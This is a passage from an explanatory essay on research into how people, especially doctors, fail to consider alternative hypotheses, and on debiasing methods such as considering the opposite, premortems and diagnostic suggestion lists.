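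The familiar solution must have kept the shorter checkmate from coming to mind, because the shorter one was better and an expert who saw it would have switched to it. In the sampling model, by contrast, a strong hypothesis persists because people reject most of the weaker ones that occur to them. The result is also a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on what people say they considered.

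People overlook other causes when they predict an effect, but not when they work back from an effect to its cause. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach and colleagues therefore suggest that turning a problem into a diagnostic question, which asks what caused an effect, can reduce bias.

A simple calculation shows one possible reason for the difference. Suppose that a virus makes 60% of infected people cough, and that other things, such as smoke or allergies, independently make 30% of everyone cough. The probability that an infected person coughs is

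0.6 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.72.

Someone who forgets the other causes will say 0.60, which is too low but looks perfectly reasonable. Now suppose that half the people in a waiting room have the virus, and that one of them coughs. The probability that this person is infected is

(0.5 × 0.72) / (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.71.

Someone who forgets the other causes of a cough has to conclude that the person is certainly infected. Few people would accept that, so the diagnostic question may remind them that other causes exist. Neglecting alternatives also doesn't always make people overconfident. In this example, it makes them underestimate how likely the cough is, because the other causes would make it more likely.

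### Doctors' first impressions

Doctors usually reason from effects to causes, so this evidence suggests they will allow for other explanations. But a doctor can accept that something else might explain a cough without thinking of lung cancer. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues tested how much diagnosis depends on thinking of cancer early.

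Ninety family doctors in Britain held simulated online consultations with six patients, three of whom could have had cancer. Each of the three had a persistent symptom, such as a six-week cough, that could be due to a common condition the patient already had. None had an alarming symptom such as coughing up blood. The doctors read a short description of the patient, then asked for any further information they wanted. With two of these patients they thought aloud, and the researchers noted whether they mentioned cancer before asking anything.

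When doctors mentioned cancer at the start, they included it in their final diagnoses in 62% of consultations (67 of 108), compared with 25% (26 of 104) when they did not. The odds of an appropriate referral were also about twice as high when they had mentioned it. Doctors who mentioned cancer asked more questions that could produce evidence of it, which explained 29% of the link between first impression and diagnosis. The rest must have other causes, such as how the doctors interpreted the answers.

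Patients whom the doctor had not referred came back some weeks later, no better and with new symptoms such as tiredness. Some also had abnormal test results. Appropriate referrals rose from 33% of first consultations to 57% of second ones, but cancer diagnoses rose only from 49% to 53%. Many doctors seem to have recognised that something was wrong without changing their minds about what it was. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the patients who came back were those whose doctors had been less worried the first time.

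The study does not prove that the first impression caused the later diagnosis. Nobody assigned doctors to think of cancer, and those who thought of it may have been more alert to it throughout. The researchers also left out 85 of the 297 think-aloud consultations because the doctor said too little to show whether cancer had come to mind. If it had not come to mind in any of these, the odds of diagnosing cancer would be 2.4 times as high for doctors who mentioned it, instead of 4.9 times. Stronger evidence for a causal effect comes from *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), in which doctors in simulated consultations became more accurate when they received a list of possible diagnoses at the start.

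Records of real patients show a similar pattern. In six out of ten cancer cases in a Danish study, *Alignment between the patient's cancer worry and the GP's cancer suspicion*, the patient, the doctor or both had not considered cancer or another serious disease at the first visit. These patients tended to wait longer for a referral, and a long wait was most likely when neither the patient nor the doctor had considered serious disease. Vague symptoms could explain part of this link, since they make a doctor less suspicious and a cancer harder to identify.

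### What reviews of diagnostic errors can tell us

In medicine, premature closure means accepting a diagnosis and ending the search before considering plausible alternatives. Reviews of diagnostic errors often find a similar failure. In *Errors in Diagnosing Infectious Diseases*, Haddad, Sheybani and colleagues (2021) collected 465 errors that doctors in the Iranian city of Mashhad had made or witnessed. Failure to generate the right hypothesis occurred in 56% of them, more than errors at any other stage of diagnosis. In *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, Harada, Miyagami and colleagues (2021) asked 33 junior doctors about their most memorable error, and 78% blamed a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis. They cite an earlier American study of 583 errors in which this was also the most common cause, but accounted for only 18%.

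The gap between 18% and 78% is probably due largely to how the researchers asked. The American doctors named one main cause for each error, while the Japanese doctors could name several. Nearly as many of the Japanese doctors (77%) blamed an inaccurate or misinterpreted medical history. In Mashhad, 133 of the 259 failures to generate the right hypothesis also involved a mistake in taking the history. A doctor who never learns that a patient has been abroad has little reason to think of malaria. She did fail to consider it, but teaching her to ask better questions might help more than telling her to consider more diseases.

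These reviews also rely on hindsight. The doctors knew the correct diagnosis when they described the error, so they were bound to notice that they hadn't considered it. The junior doctors in Japan had also just heard a short lecture on cognitive biases in diagnosis. And the reviews include only errors, not the consultations in which a doctor settled on the first diagnosis that came to mind and was right. Without those, nobody can calculate how often stopping early leads to a mistake.

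### When one hypothesis at a time is enough

Stopping at the first satisfactory answer may be a good policy overall. In *Selective hypothesis testing*, Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) distinguish this approach from comparison, in which people generate several hypotheses and accept the best one. In selective testing, people check one hypothesis against some standard, accept it if it passes, and move to another if it fails. For example, someone predicting who will win a basketball championship can ask whether the Chicago Bulls look like champions without examining every other team. This works if she knows what champions look like.

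Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that people develop such standards to avoid slow, laborious comparisons. They add that most experiments record only what happens to a single hypothesis. That makes the method look worse than it is, because people who reject one hypothesis usually go on to test others. They call much of their account of when the method works speculative, since few experiments had addressed the question.

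Suppose a machine has broken down, and the cause is A with a probability of 70%, B with 20% or C with 10%. A mechanic checks the causes one at a time and accepts the first that passes. The true cause always passes its check, but a false one sometimes does too. The table shows how often she is wrong, depending on how often a false cause passes and which cause she checks first.

| A false cause passes its check | Wrong if she checks A, then B, then C | Wrong if she checks C, then A, then B |
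|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 2% | 5% |
| 50% of the time | 18% | 50% |

If she starts with A, the most likely cause, checking all three before deciding would not make her more accurate. Whenever A passes, it is still the most likely cause, even if B and C pass too. With the better check, she needs only 1.4 checks on average instead of three. The method does badly when the check is weak and she starts with an unlikely cause, perhaps because a customer suggested it or because she saw the same fault yesterday.

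Positive tests can be efficient for a similar reason. Klayman and Ha use the example of an astronomer with a hypothesis about which kinds of stars have planets. Suppose that 50 stars out of 1,000 have planets, and that the hypothesis picks out 50 stars, 40 of which do. If she examines a star that the hypothesis picks out, there is a 20% chance that it has no planets and refutes the hypothesis. If she examines one of the other 950, the chance of a refutation is only about 1%, because just ten of them have planets. A positive test is therefore much more likely to expose a mistake when the property is rare and the hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have the property.

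Both arguments depend on the assumption that the possibilities are already known. The mechanic has causes A, B and C on her list, and if the real cause is a fourth, she won't find it by checking those three in the right order. If she rules out all three, she will at least know that something is missing, but if one of them passes its test by chance, she will stop looking.

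## Asking people to think of alternatives

If people stop at the first explanation that seems to work, one remedy is to ask them for another. In the exercise psychologists call consider-an-alternative, people explain how a different outcome or hypothesis could be true before they make a judgment. This might bring a new hypothesis to mind or make people weigh one they already knew about. Most experiments have supplied the possible answers in advance, so they mainly test the second effect. Most have also measured confidence, and few have checked whether people reached the right answer more often.

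### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. For each question, people chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. They answered ten questions this way. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

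| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without writing reasons | 72.0% | 62.9% | 9.1 points |
| After writing reasons | 69.7% | 66.9% | 2.8 points |

Overconfidence fell by more than two-thirds. Most of the fall came from the four-point rise in correct answers, which was not statistically significant. The drop in confidence was smaller but significant. The safest reading is that writing reasons made people's confidence more realistic and may also have made them slightly more accurate.

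In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that were right. The typical gap between the two fell from about 12 percentage points to 9.5. People found it hard to write contradicting reasons, and 11 of the 66 asked for them wrote mostly supporting ones.

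Writing one supporting and one contradicting reason did not reliably help. The contradicting reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones. Having another 44 people write both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help either. People who have just argued for an answer may write the counterargument only because they were asked to.

In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had a strong reason for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.66), but the strength of their reasons for the other answer was unrelated to their confidence (0.00). If people had weighed each contradicting reason, strong ones should have lowered their confidence more than weak ones. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for contradicting reasons lowers people's confidence in all their answers, but that they still rely on the supporting reasons to decide which answers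 they are surest of.

These experiments gave participants both answers, so nobody had to think of a hypothesis. The results are about confidence and accuracy when the possibilities are already known.

### Considering the opposite

People tend to find a study more convincing when they like its conclusion. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether considering the opposite possibility reduces this tendency. In one of the two experiments, people with strong views on a social issue read new evidence about it and were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. The other experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias, whereas telling people to be fair and unbiased did not.

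This suggests that people need a procedure, because they can want to do better without knowing what to do differently. Koriat and colleagues cite a similar finding about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once it is known. Having people explain how a different outcome could have happened reduced the bias, but warning them about it and urging them to work harder did not.

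Motivation may still matter. Schuette and Fazio found in 1995 that people evaluated evidence without the usual bias when they expected to justify their judgments to others and have them compared with experts' judgments. That is a much stronger incentive than a request to be fair. People who fear being wrong also think of more hypotheses. In a study by Mayseless and Kruglanski, people tried to identify everyday objects, such as a comb, from photographs at unusual angles. Those with a greater need for a definite answer produced fewer hypotheses and were more confident in the one they chose.

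The method also works on at least some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts in a real-world setting a starting value, or anchor, and then asked them for an estimate. Experts who listed arguments against the anchor were less influenced by it. They could do this without thinking of a better number, and the study, like the one by Lord and colleagues, measured bias in people's judgments, not how many hypotheses they considered.

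### Why a second explanation helps

Explaining one outcome tends to make people think it more likely, and explaining a second outcome tends to undo this. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested three possible reasons. People might choose a point halfway between the two outcomes. They might become unsure and choose the middle of the scale. Or, having found the second outcome plausible, they might imagine further outcomes on their own and judge by which is easiest to imagine. Earlier experiments could not distinguish these possibilities because they used two opposite outcomes, whose midpoint is also the middle of the scale.

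Hirt and Markman therefore used questions with more than two answers. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and judged whether taking risks goes with success in the job. The information showed no connection, so students could find some support for any view. Some students explained why one possible relationship (positive, negative or none) might hold, others explained two of these in turn, and a control group explained none. Everyone then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) through 7 (none) to 13 (highly positive). The average rating was 8.2 in the control group, 10.1 among students who explained only a positive relationship, 5.9 among those who explained only a negative one, and 8.1 among those who explained only the absence of one.

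The table shows what each account predicts for students who explained two relationships. The figures for splitting the difference are averages of the ratings from students who explained only one relationship. If people imagine further outcomes, their ratings should be close to the control group's.

| Relationships explained | Splitting the difference | Plain uncertainty | Imagining further outcomes | Actual ratings, by order of explaining |
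|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and none | 7.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.2 and 8.5 |
| Positive and negative | 8.0 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.7 and 8.9 |
| Positive and none | 9.1 | 7 | about 8.2 | 8.4 and 8.6 |

The ratings hardly varied with the pair of relationships explained, which is evidence against students having simply averaged the two. All the ratings were above 7, which is evidence against students having simply been unsure. Students who explained two relationships were also as confident in their ratings as the others, and 27% of them hedged when giving their reasons, about the same as the 23% of students who explained one.

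Hirt and Markman also counted how many of the three possible relationships students mentioned when they justified their ratings. Students who had explained two relationships mentioned 1.58 on average, compared with 1.29 for those who had explained one. They mentioned the relationships they had not explained as often as the ones they had, which fits the idea that they imagined outcomes beyond those they explained. But the control group mentioned 1.55, so the second explanation may only have returned students to the range of possibilities they would have considered without explaining anything.

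In the second study, 548 students predicted a match between two fictional school football teams. Explaining a second result removed the bias even when the same team won in both, for instance by a wide margin and then by a narrow one. Compared with the control group's, the facts these students remembered still favoured the team whose win they had explained, but their predictions no longer followed their memories. So a second explanation can reduce bias without balancing what people remember, and it doesn't have to explain the opposite result.

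The alternative has to be plausible. In the third study, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division in the 1993 season and estimated the probability that the Montreal Expos would win the division.

| Explained beforehand | Estimated probability that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| The Expos winning | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
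| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. Fans who also had to explain why the Marlins might win stayed almost as confident in an Expos victory as fans who had explained only why the Expos might win.

The best evidence that people imagined further outcomes comes from the Philadelphia Phillies, a team that nobody was asked to explain. Fans who explained the Cardinals or the Cubs as well as the Expos did not rank that second team any higher, but they moved up the Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. They predicted an average finish of 2.0 for the Phillies, compared with 3.2 among fans who had explained only the Expos. Few other results in this research address whether people take the correct answer seriously. However, the fans had read about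 all seven teams beforehand, so the second explanation drew their attention to a known possibility rather than a new one.

The control group's estimates were probably too high as well. On average, these fans ranked the Phillies slightly ahead of the Expos, but gave the Expos a 46% chance. If they had given the Phillies the same chance, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly strong. Support theory predicts this kind of excess when a question names a single team. In all three studies, a second explanation removed a bias that the first had created. None of the studies shows that explaining another outcome improves the judgment of someone who has not just argued for one.

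### When asking for more backfires

Asking people for ten alternatives can work less well than asking for only a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in two experiments reported in *When Debiasing Backfires*. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won, and some of these then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Students estimated the probability of the other side winning in the first experiment, and the probability of the actual result in the second. The table gives all the answers as probabilities of the reported result.

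| | Not told who won | Told, listed nothing | Told, listed two ways | Told, listed ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (56 students) | 45% | – | 55% | 76% |
| Second experiment (79 students) | 48% | 58% | 54% | 68% |

Students who had to list ten ways the war could have gone differently were the most convinced that it had been bound to end as it did. They listed only 6.7 on average in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. Sanna and colleagues argue that students found the task difficult and took this as a sign that there were few such ways. In the second experiment, the harder students found the task, the more probable they thought the actual result (a correlation of 0.78). People who listed causes of failure for a fault tree seem to have interpreted difficulty in the same way.

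Listing two ways has only weak evidence behind it, though it is often reported as a success. In the second experiment it lowered the estimate from 58% to 54%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The groups had only about 20 students each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Students might also have been discouraged by the quality of their ideas. The eighth way for the Gurkhas to win is probably worse than the second, and a list of weak ideas is some evidence that no strong ones exist. Two later studies make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In Sanna and Schwarz's *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), people listed four or twelve ways in which a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of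 knowledge, whose estimates tended to move the other way. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, some people contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives, which makes thinking feel harder without making the ideas worse. They rated the known outcome as more likely than people who did not frown.

Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, found the same pattern when they varied the plausibility of the alternative instead of the number. Their participants, 228 students who knew about basketball, explained why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Some then explained a victory for the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, and gave Portland a lower chance than people who had explained only Portland. Others explained a victory for the Los Angeles Clippers, who were consistently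 awful, and gave Portland a higher chance. The implausible alternative therefore made estimates worse, whereas in the baseball study it had only failed to improve them.

The effect depended on what Hirt and colleagues call the need for structure, a preference for simple and settled views. People low in this need responded strongly to the Lakers explanation, while those high in it barely responded. In a separate task, participants named either two or eight rivals to a favourite. Those with a low need for structure gave the favourite a lower chance after naming two than after naming eight, as if they were going by how easy the task had been. Those with a high need did the reverse, as if they were going by the length of the list. Asking everyone for the same number of alternatives can therefore have opposite effects on different people.

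Asking for one or two serious alternatives, or for as many as people can easily find, avoids most of this risk. Koriat and colleagues asked people for every reason but set no minimum, and people wrote about three per question, counting reasons for and against both answers. Anyone who sets a quota could warn people that everyone finds it hard to fill.

### Does the habit carry over?

Hirt and colleagues also tested whether considering alternatives on one subject makes people more open-minded about another. After explaining a win for Portland, some students looked at a list of 15 American football teams or 15 television comedies in which experts had picked a favourite. They named two or eight others with a legitimate chance of winning, then returned to basketball. Students with a low need for structure gave Portland a lower chance if they had named two rivals than if they had named eight, and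 this was as true after comedies as after football. Those who had named two also gave a higher ranking to the Sacramento Kings, who were leading the division but whom nobody had asked them about. Students with a high need for structure showed no such difference.

The comparison is between easy and hard versions of the same exercise, so part of the difference could come from harm done by naming eight rivals rather than from the benefit of naming two. The students also made their basketball predictions right after the exercise, so the result does not show that they would still be more open-minded a week later.

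Galinsky and Moskowitz had earlier found a carry-over effect on problem solving, which is closer to thinking of new hypotheses. Some participants read about someone at a rock concert who narrowly won or missed a trip to Hawaii by changing seats, a story that invites thoughts about what might have been. They did better than participants who read a version without the seat change on a puzzle that requires noticing that an object can serve a second purpose. Unlike most studies of alternatives, this one measured whether people found a solution.

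People might also need less prompting to consider alternatives if they first learn about competing hypotheses by telling them apart. McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, taught people about two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. Some learned to distinguish patients with one illness from patients with the other. Others learned about each illness separately, by comparing patients who had it with patients who did not. Everyone then judged patients who certainly had one of the two. People who had learned to tell the illnesses apart tended to consider both when they asked for information, stated their confidence and made a diagnosis, while the others tended to neglect the alternative.

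McKenzie's discussion includes an example of why this matters. Suppose that 60% of patients with puneria cough, and 90% of those with zymosis. Someone who considers only puneria will regard a cough as a sign of it, since most puneria patients cough. But if the two illnesses are equally common, a cough lowers the probability of puneria from 50% to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 40%.

People who have learned to contrast the illnesses see this at once. The method requires a teacher who knows in advance which hypotheses students will have to choose between, which is possible in medical training but not for a new problem.

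### Problems with no list of answers

In the studies of football, baseball and trivia, participants could see the possible answers or already knew them. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, gave students a problem with no list of possible answers. The students read a short case about possible employee theft at a fast-food chain and said what they thought was happening. One group gave a single explanation. Another gave an explanation, then imagined it was wrong and gave a different one. A third had to develop two good explanations from the start, as business planners do when they write several scenarios.

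The first experiment gave 204 psychology students a 135-word description of a case. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored how detailed the students' explanations were and counted the questions they wanted to ask. Students told to give two explanations gave more detailed second explanations than students asked for one, some of whom volunteered a second. The two-explanation group's first explanations were no less detailed. That group also wanted to ask about a wider range of matters and was less willing to act without further information, though both effects were small.

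The second experiment, with 219 business students, used a longer description and added a policy on staff meals, a page of accounts and a plan of the store. Students who gave two explanations were again less willing to act at once, but they no longer wanted to ask more questions overall. Those who gave fuller second explanations wanted to ask more, but having to give two explanations also seems to have reduced students' wish for information in some other way, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Litchfield and Fan suggest that people who have produced two explanations from a lot of material may conclude that they already have enough information.

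Students were more confident in their second explanation when they developed it alongside the first than when they imagined that the first was wrong, and they were no less confident in the first. This is useful if the aim is to keep a second hypothesis under investigation. It may also have a drawback, since in the second experiment students who were more confident in their second explanation were more willing to act without further information.

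The experiments measured detail, confidence, curiosity and willingness to act. The case has no known solution, so the experiments can't show whether students who gave two explanations were more likely to include the true one. Asking for only two explanations also limits the search. The mechanics who thought aloud about a car produced more than three hypotheses without prompting and still missed most of the possible causes.

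### Imagining failure

The premortem applies a similar idea to plans. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for teams about to start a project. The members imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why. In ordinary planning, success is the focal hypothesis and people may think it disloyal to raise doubts, but in a premortem everyone is asked for them.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people give more reasons for an event if they imagine that it has definitely happened than if they think it only might. Reasons for an imaginary event can't be right or wrong, so the result shows that people had more ideas, not that the ideas were more accurate. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, lowered their confidence in it more than criticising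 it or listing its advantages and disadvantages did.

A fall in confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but a premortem will probably lower confidence in a good plan too, because explaining an outcome makes it seem more probable. A premortem should therefore be judged by whether people list the causes that later do damage, and whether they change the plan in response to their list. The hindsight experiments also suggest that if a team has to list, say, ten causes and struggles to reach the tenth, its members may conclude that the plan is safer than they had thought.

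### Asking what is unknown

People can ask what information they are missing instead of arguing for another answer. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) define an unknown as a fact that people lack and that would change their confidence if they had it. Their example is the American debate before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Most observers didn't know why Saddam Hussein refused to cooperate with weapons inspectors. He might have been hiding weapons, or he might have wanted his enemies to believe he had weapons when he didn't. Noticing this gap would have given people a reason to be less certain, even though it added no new evidence.

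In the first study by Walters and colleagues, 134 students answered trivia questions with two possible answers, and listed reasons for feeling more or less confident about three of them. They later rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). On the three questions, they were 67.4% confident and 62.2% correct. A student whose reasons scored one point higher on this scale was about three percentage points less confident, and also less overconfident. Whether the reasons favoured the chosen answer explained only 2% of the differences in confidence between students, and adding the ratings of unknowns raised this to 15%. Walters and colleagues acknowledge that people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they didn't know.

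The second study directly tested the effect of considering unknowns. Its 254 participants answered eight questions with four possible answers each and could earn money for performing well. Some listed what they didn't know before stating their confidence, some listed reasons for an answer they had not chosen, and some did neither. A third study also asked people to list unknowns first. Considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than considering an alternative did. It lowered confidence on subjects where people were overconfident and did not change it where their confidence was about right or too low, which is an advantage over any method that makes people less sure of everything.

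Considering the unknowns is meant to correct only people's confidence. Walters and colleagues expect that arguing for another answer will sometimes lead people to switch to it and be right more often, but they don't expect this from listing unknowns. They overstate the evidence for this gain. They report that correct answers rose from 62.9% to 69.7% in the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, but 69.7% was the average confidence, and correct answers rose only to 66.9%.

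The two methods may not be so different when nobody has supplied a list of answers. In 2002, an observer looking for missing facts might have asked why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate, and so thought of a new hypothesis, that he was bluffing. Multiple-choice trivia questions can't test this, because the right answer is always listed.

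## Giving people alternatives they did not think of

Asking a doctor for another explanation won't help if she has never heard of the right disease. But she can learn of it from another person, a printed checklist or a computer program. Medicine is the best field for testing whether this works, because researchers can write cases with a known diagnosis and count how many doctors reach it.

A suggestion can fail because it lengthens the doctor's list without adding the right disease, or because she still prefers another disease after the right one is added. Many studies measure only the length of the list or whether the right disease is on it, and neither guarantees a better final diagnosis.

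### Suggestions before and after the questions

Most diagnostic software gives its advice late. Doctors type in their findings only after they have questioned the patient and decided they need help, and by then their first hypothesis has shaped their questions. Often they never decide they need help. When junior doctors treating children could consult a program called Isabel, they looked at its advice only about 2% of the time.

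Kostopoulou and colleagues therefore tried giving the suggestions first. They recruited 297 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), each of whom diagnosed nine simulated patients on a computer while a researcher answered their questions by telephone. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. Every case had one correct diagnosis and a more common rival that explained some of the symptoms. For example, a patient with ovarian cancer could seem to have irritable bowel syndrome.

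One group of GPs worked without help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. An existing program had generated the list from what a GP knows when the patient walks in, such as age, sex, medical history and the main complaint. The list contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the right one. The remaining GPs gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diseases that their own questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

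GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without help, 69% with early suggestions and 65% with late suggestions. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with early suggestions as without help (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), while the gain from late suggestions could have been due to chance. Early suggestions would produce about one extra correct diagnosis in every 17 consultations like these, though the true number could be anywhere from 9 to 146. GPs with early suggestions didn't ask noticeably more questions or take noticeably longer. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on case difficulty.

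The right disease was on the list every time, and the GPs had to keep the list on screen for at least 20 seconds. They still got 31% of cases wrong, compared with 37% without the list, so naming the right disease prevented only about a sixth of the errors. In the cases they still got wrong, the GPs must have considered the disease and rejected it, or read its name without connecting it to the patient.

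*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the trial with 150 Greek family doctors and translated cases. Early suggestions raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.67 (1.21 to 2.31). Combining the two trials gives a factor of 1.40. The same research group ran both trials with the same cases, so the Greek result shows that the effect holds in another health system but not that it would hold for other diseases.

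The researchers then built the suggestions into the software that GPs use for patient records, and tested it with actors playing patients. Each of 34 London GPs saw six actors with the usual software and, an average of 11 days later, six others with the new tool. The tool showed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the patient's complaint. The GPs' working diagnosis was right in 50% of consultations without the tool and 58% with it. The share of appropriate decisions about treatment and referral also rose, from 59% to 66%, and the GPs didn't order significantly more tests.

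The GPs could also record other diagnoses they were still considering. Without the tool, they recorded the right diagnosis in 120 of 204 consultations and made it their working diagnosis in 101 of those. With the tool, the figures were 138 and 119. So in each session, GPs recorded the right diagnosis but preferred another in 19 consultations. The tool led GPs to list the right disease more often, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at choosing from their lists.

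The GPs always used the tool in their second session, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Kostopoulou and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy did not rise significantly over the course of either session. But the estimated trend was upward in both, and with so few consultations it could easily be real. The two randomised trials are better evidence for early suggestions, although their doctors diagnosed simulated patients on a computer instead of seeing actors in person.

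### Why late suggestions change few minds

In both countries, doctors rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing late suggestions. One explanation is that their first hypothesis had already determined what they asked and how they understood the answers. A GP who suspects irritable bowel syndrome may never ask the question that would point to ovarian cancer. When "cancer" appears on her screen, she has no evidence for it and would have to start again. She has also just written down a diagnosis, and that alone can make people reluctant to change it.

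The evidence that late suggestions fail is less firm than the evidence that early ones work. The British result for late suggestions is compatible with an improvement in the odds of up to 37%, which is more than the estimate for early ones. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that compared the two more directly. In it, 190 medical students and doctors each worked through 16 written cases. Their lists of possible diagnoses were significantly better when they consulted Isabel early than when they consulted it late, but the study measured the quality of the lists, not the final diagnoses.

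Three online experiments published in 2022 looked for the mechanism. The researchers expected early suggestions to make family doctors less sure of their first diagnosis, and so more willing to ask questions and change their minds. The doctors read a short description of a patient, wrote down a diagnosis and rated how certain they were. Some then saw a list of suggestions before receiving more information.

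In the first experiment, with 194 doctors, certainty fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with suggestions and by 0.72 without. Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with suggestions and 47% without. Both differences could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 248 doctors could ask for up to seven further facts about the patient, all written to favour no diagnosis. Doctors who saw suggestions did not ask for significantly more facts than those who saw none, but they rated the facts as more supportive of their own diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

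The doctors' own diagnosis was usually on the list, so they may have taken the list as confirmation. To test this, the researchers gave another group of doctors the same list without the most likely diagnosis. This group's odds of changing their minds were about twice those of doctors who had seen the full list, but did not differ reliably from those of doctors who had seen no list. Removing that diagnosis seems to have prevented the full list's harm without adding a benefit.

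The doctors' initial confidence mattered much more. Across the experiments, those who were surer of their first diagnosis asked for less information and changed their minds less often, whether or not they saw suggestions.

These experiments don't show why early suggestions worked in the earlier trials. The doctors saw the list only after writing down a diagnosis, later than the GPs in the trials, who saw it before committing themselves to one. The experiments also took 10 to 16 minutes on average and didn't measure whether the final diagnosis was right. By contrast, the GPs' notes from the sessions with actors show that without the tool they recorded mostly observations that bore on their final diagnosis, and with it they recorded others too. The tool's design may explain part of that difference, because GPs had to enter symptoms as they went along for the list to update. They recorded about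 12 symptoms per patient with the tool and fewer than two without it.

### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

The British lists always contained the right disease, but a real list can't always do so. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a checklist that sometimes omitted it. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated emergency patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group received a prompt to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students received the same prompt and a checklist of 17 diseases, which included the right diagnosis for three of their patients and omitted it for the other three. The researchers warned them that the checklist might be incomplete.

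| | No help | Prompt only | Checklist without the right diagnosis | Checklist with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the student wrote down | – | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Right diagnosis among them | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Right final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Time per patient (minutes) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

The checklist greatly improved accuracy when it included the right disease. Students considered three or four diseases in every condition, but the checklist changed which ones. The prompt alone did not reliably improve accuracy, perhaps because students listed the diseases they would have considered anyway.

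When the checklist omitted the right disease, students did slightly worse than those without help, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .60). They wrote down the right disease almost as often as students who had only the prompt (66% against 69%), but chose it less often (43% against 53%). If the harm is real, it may come from how students weighed a disease missing from the checklist, rather than from failing to think of it. The study had 87 cases in that condition, too few to establish this.

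Students were right in 75% of cases when the checklist included the right disease, 43% when it did not, and 49% when they had no checklist. At those rates, a checklist improves accuracy overall if it includes the right disease in more than 19% of cases. After allowing for how hard each case was, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that including the right disease raised accuracy by 23 points. Their confidence interval for the effect of omitting it extended to a loss of 15 points. Even if the loss were that large, the checklist would need to include the right disease only about 40% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. So a reasonably complete checklist should improve students' accuracy overall, at least with textbook cases like these.

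A bigger concern is that students were about ten points more confident with either checklist than without help, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether they were right. A list that leaves out the right disease can therefore make people surer without making them more accurate, and a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

### Checklists and software with real patients

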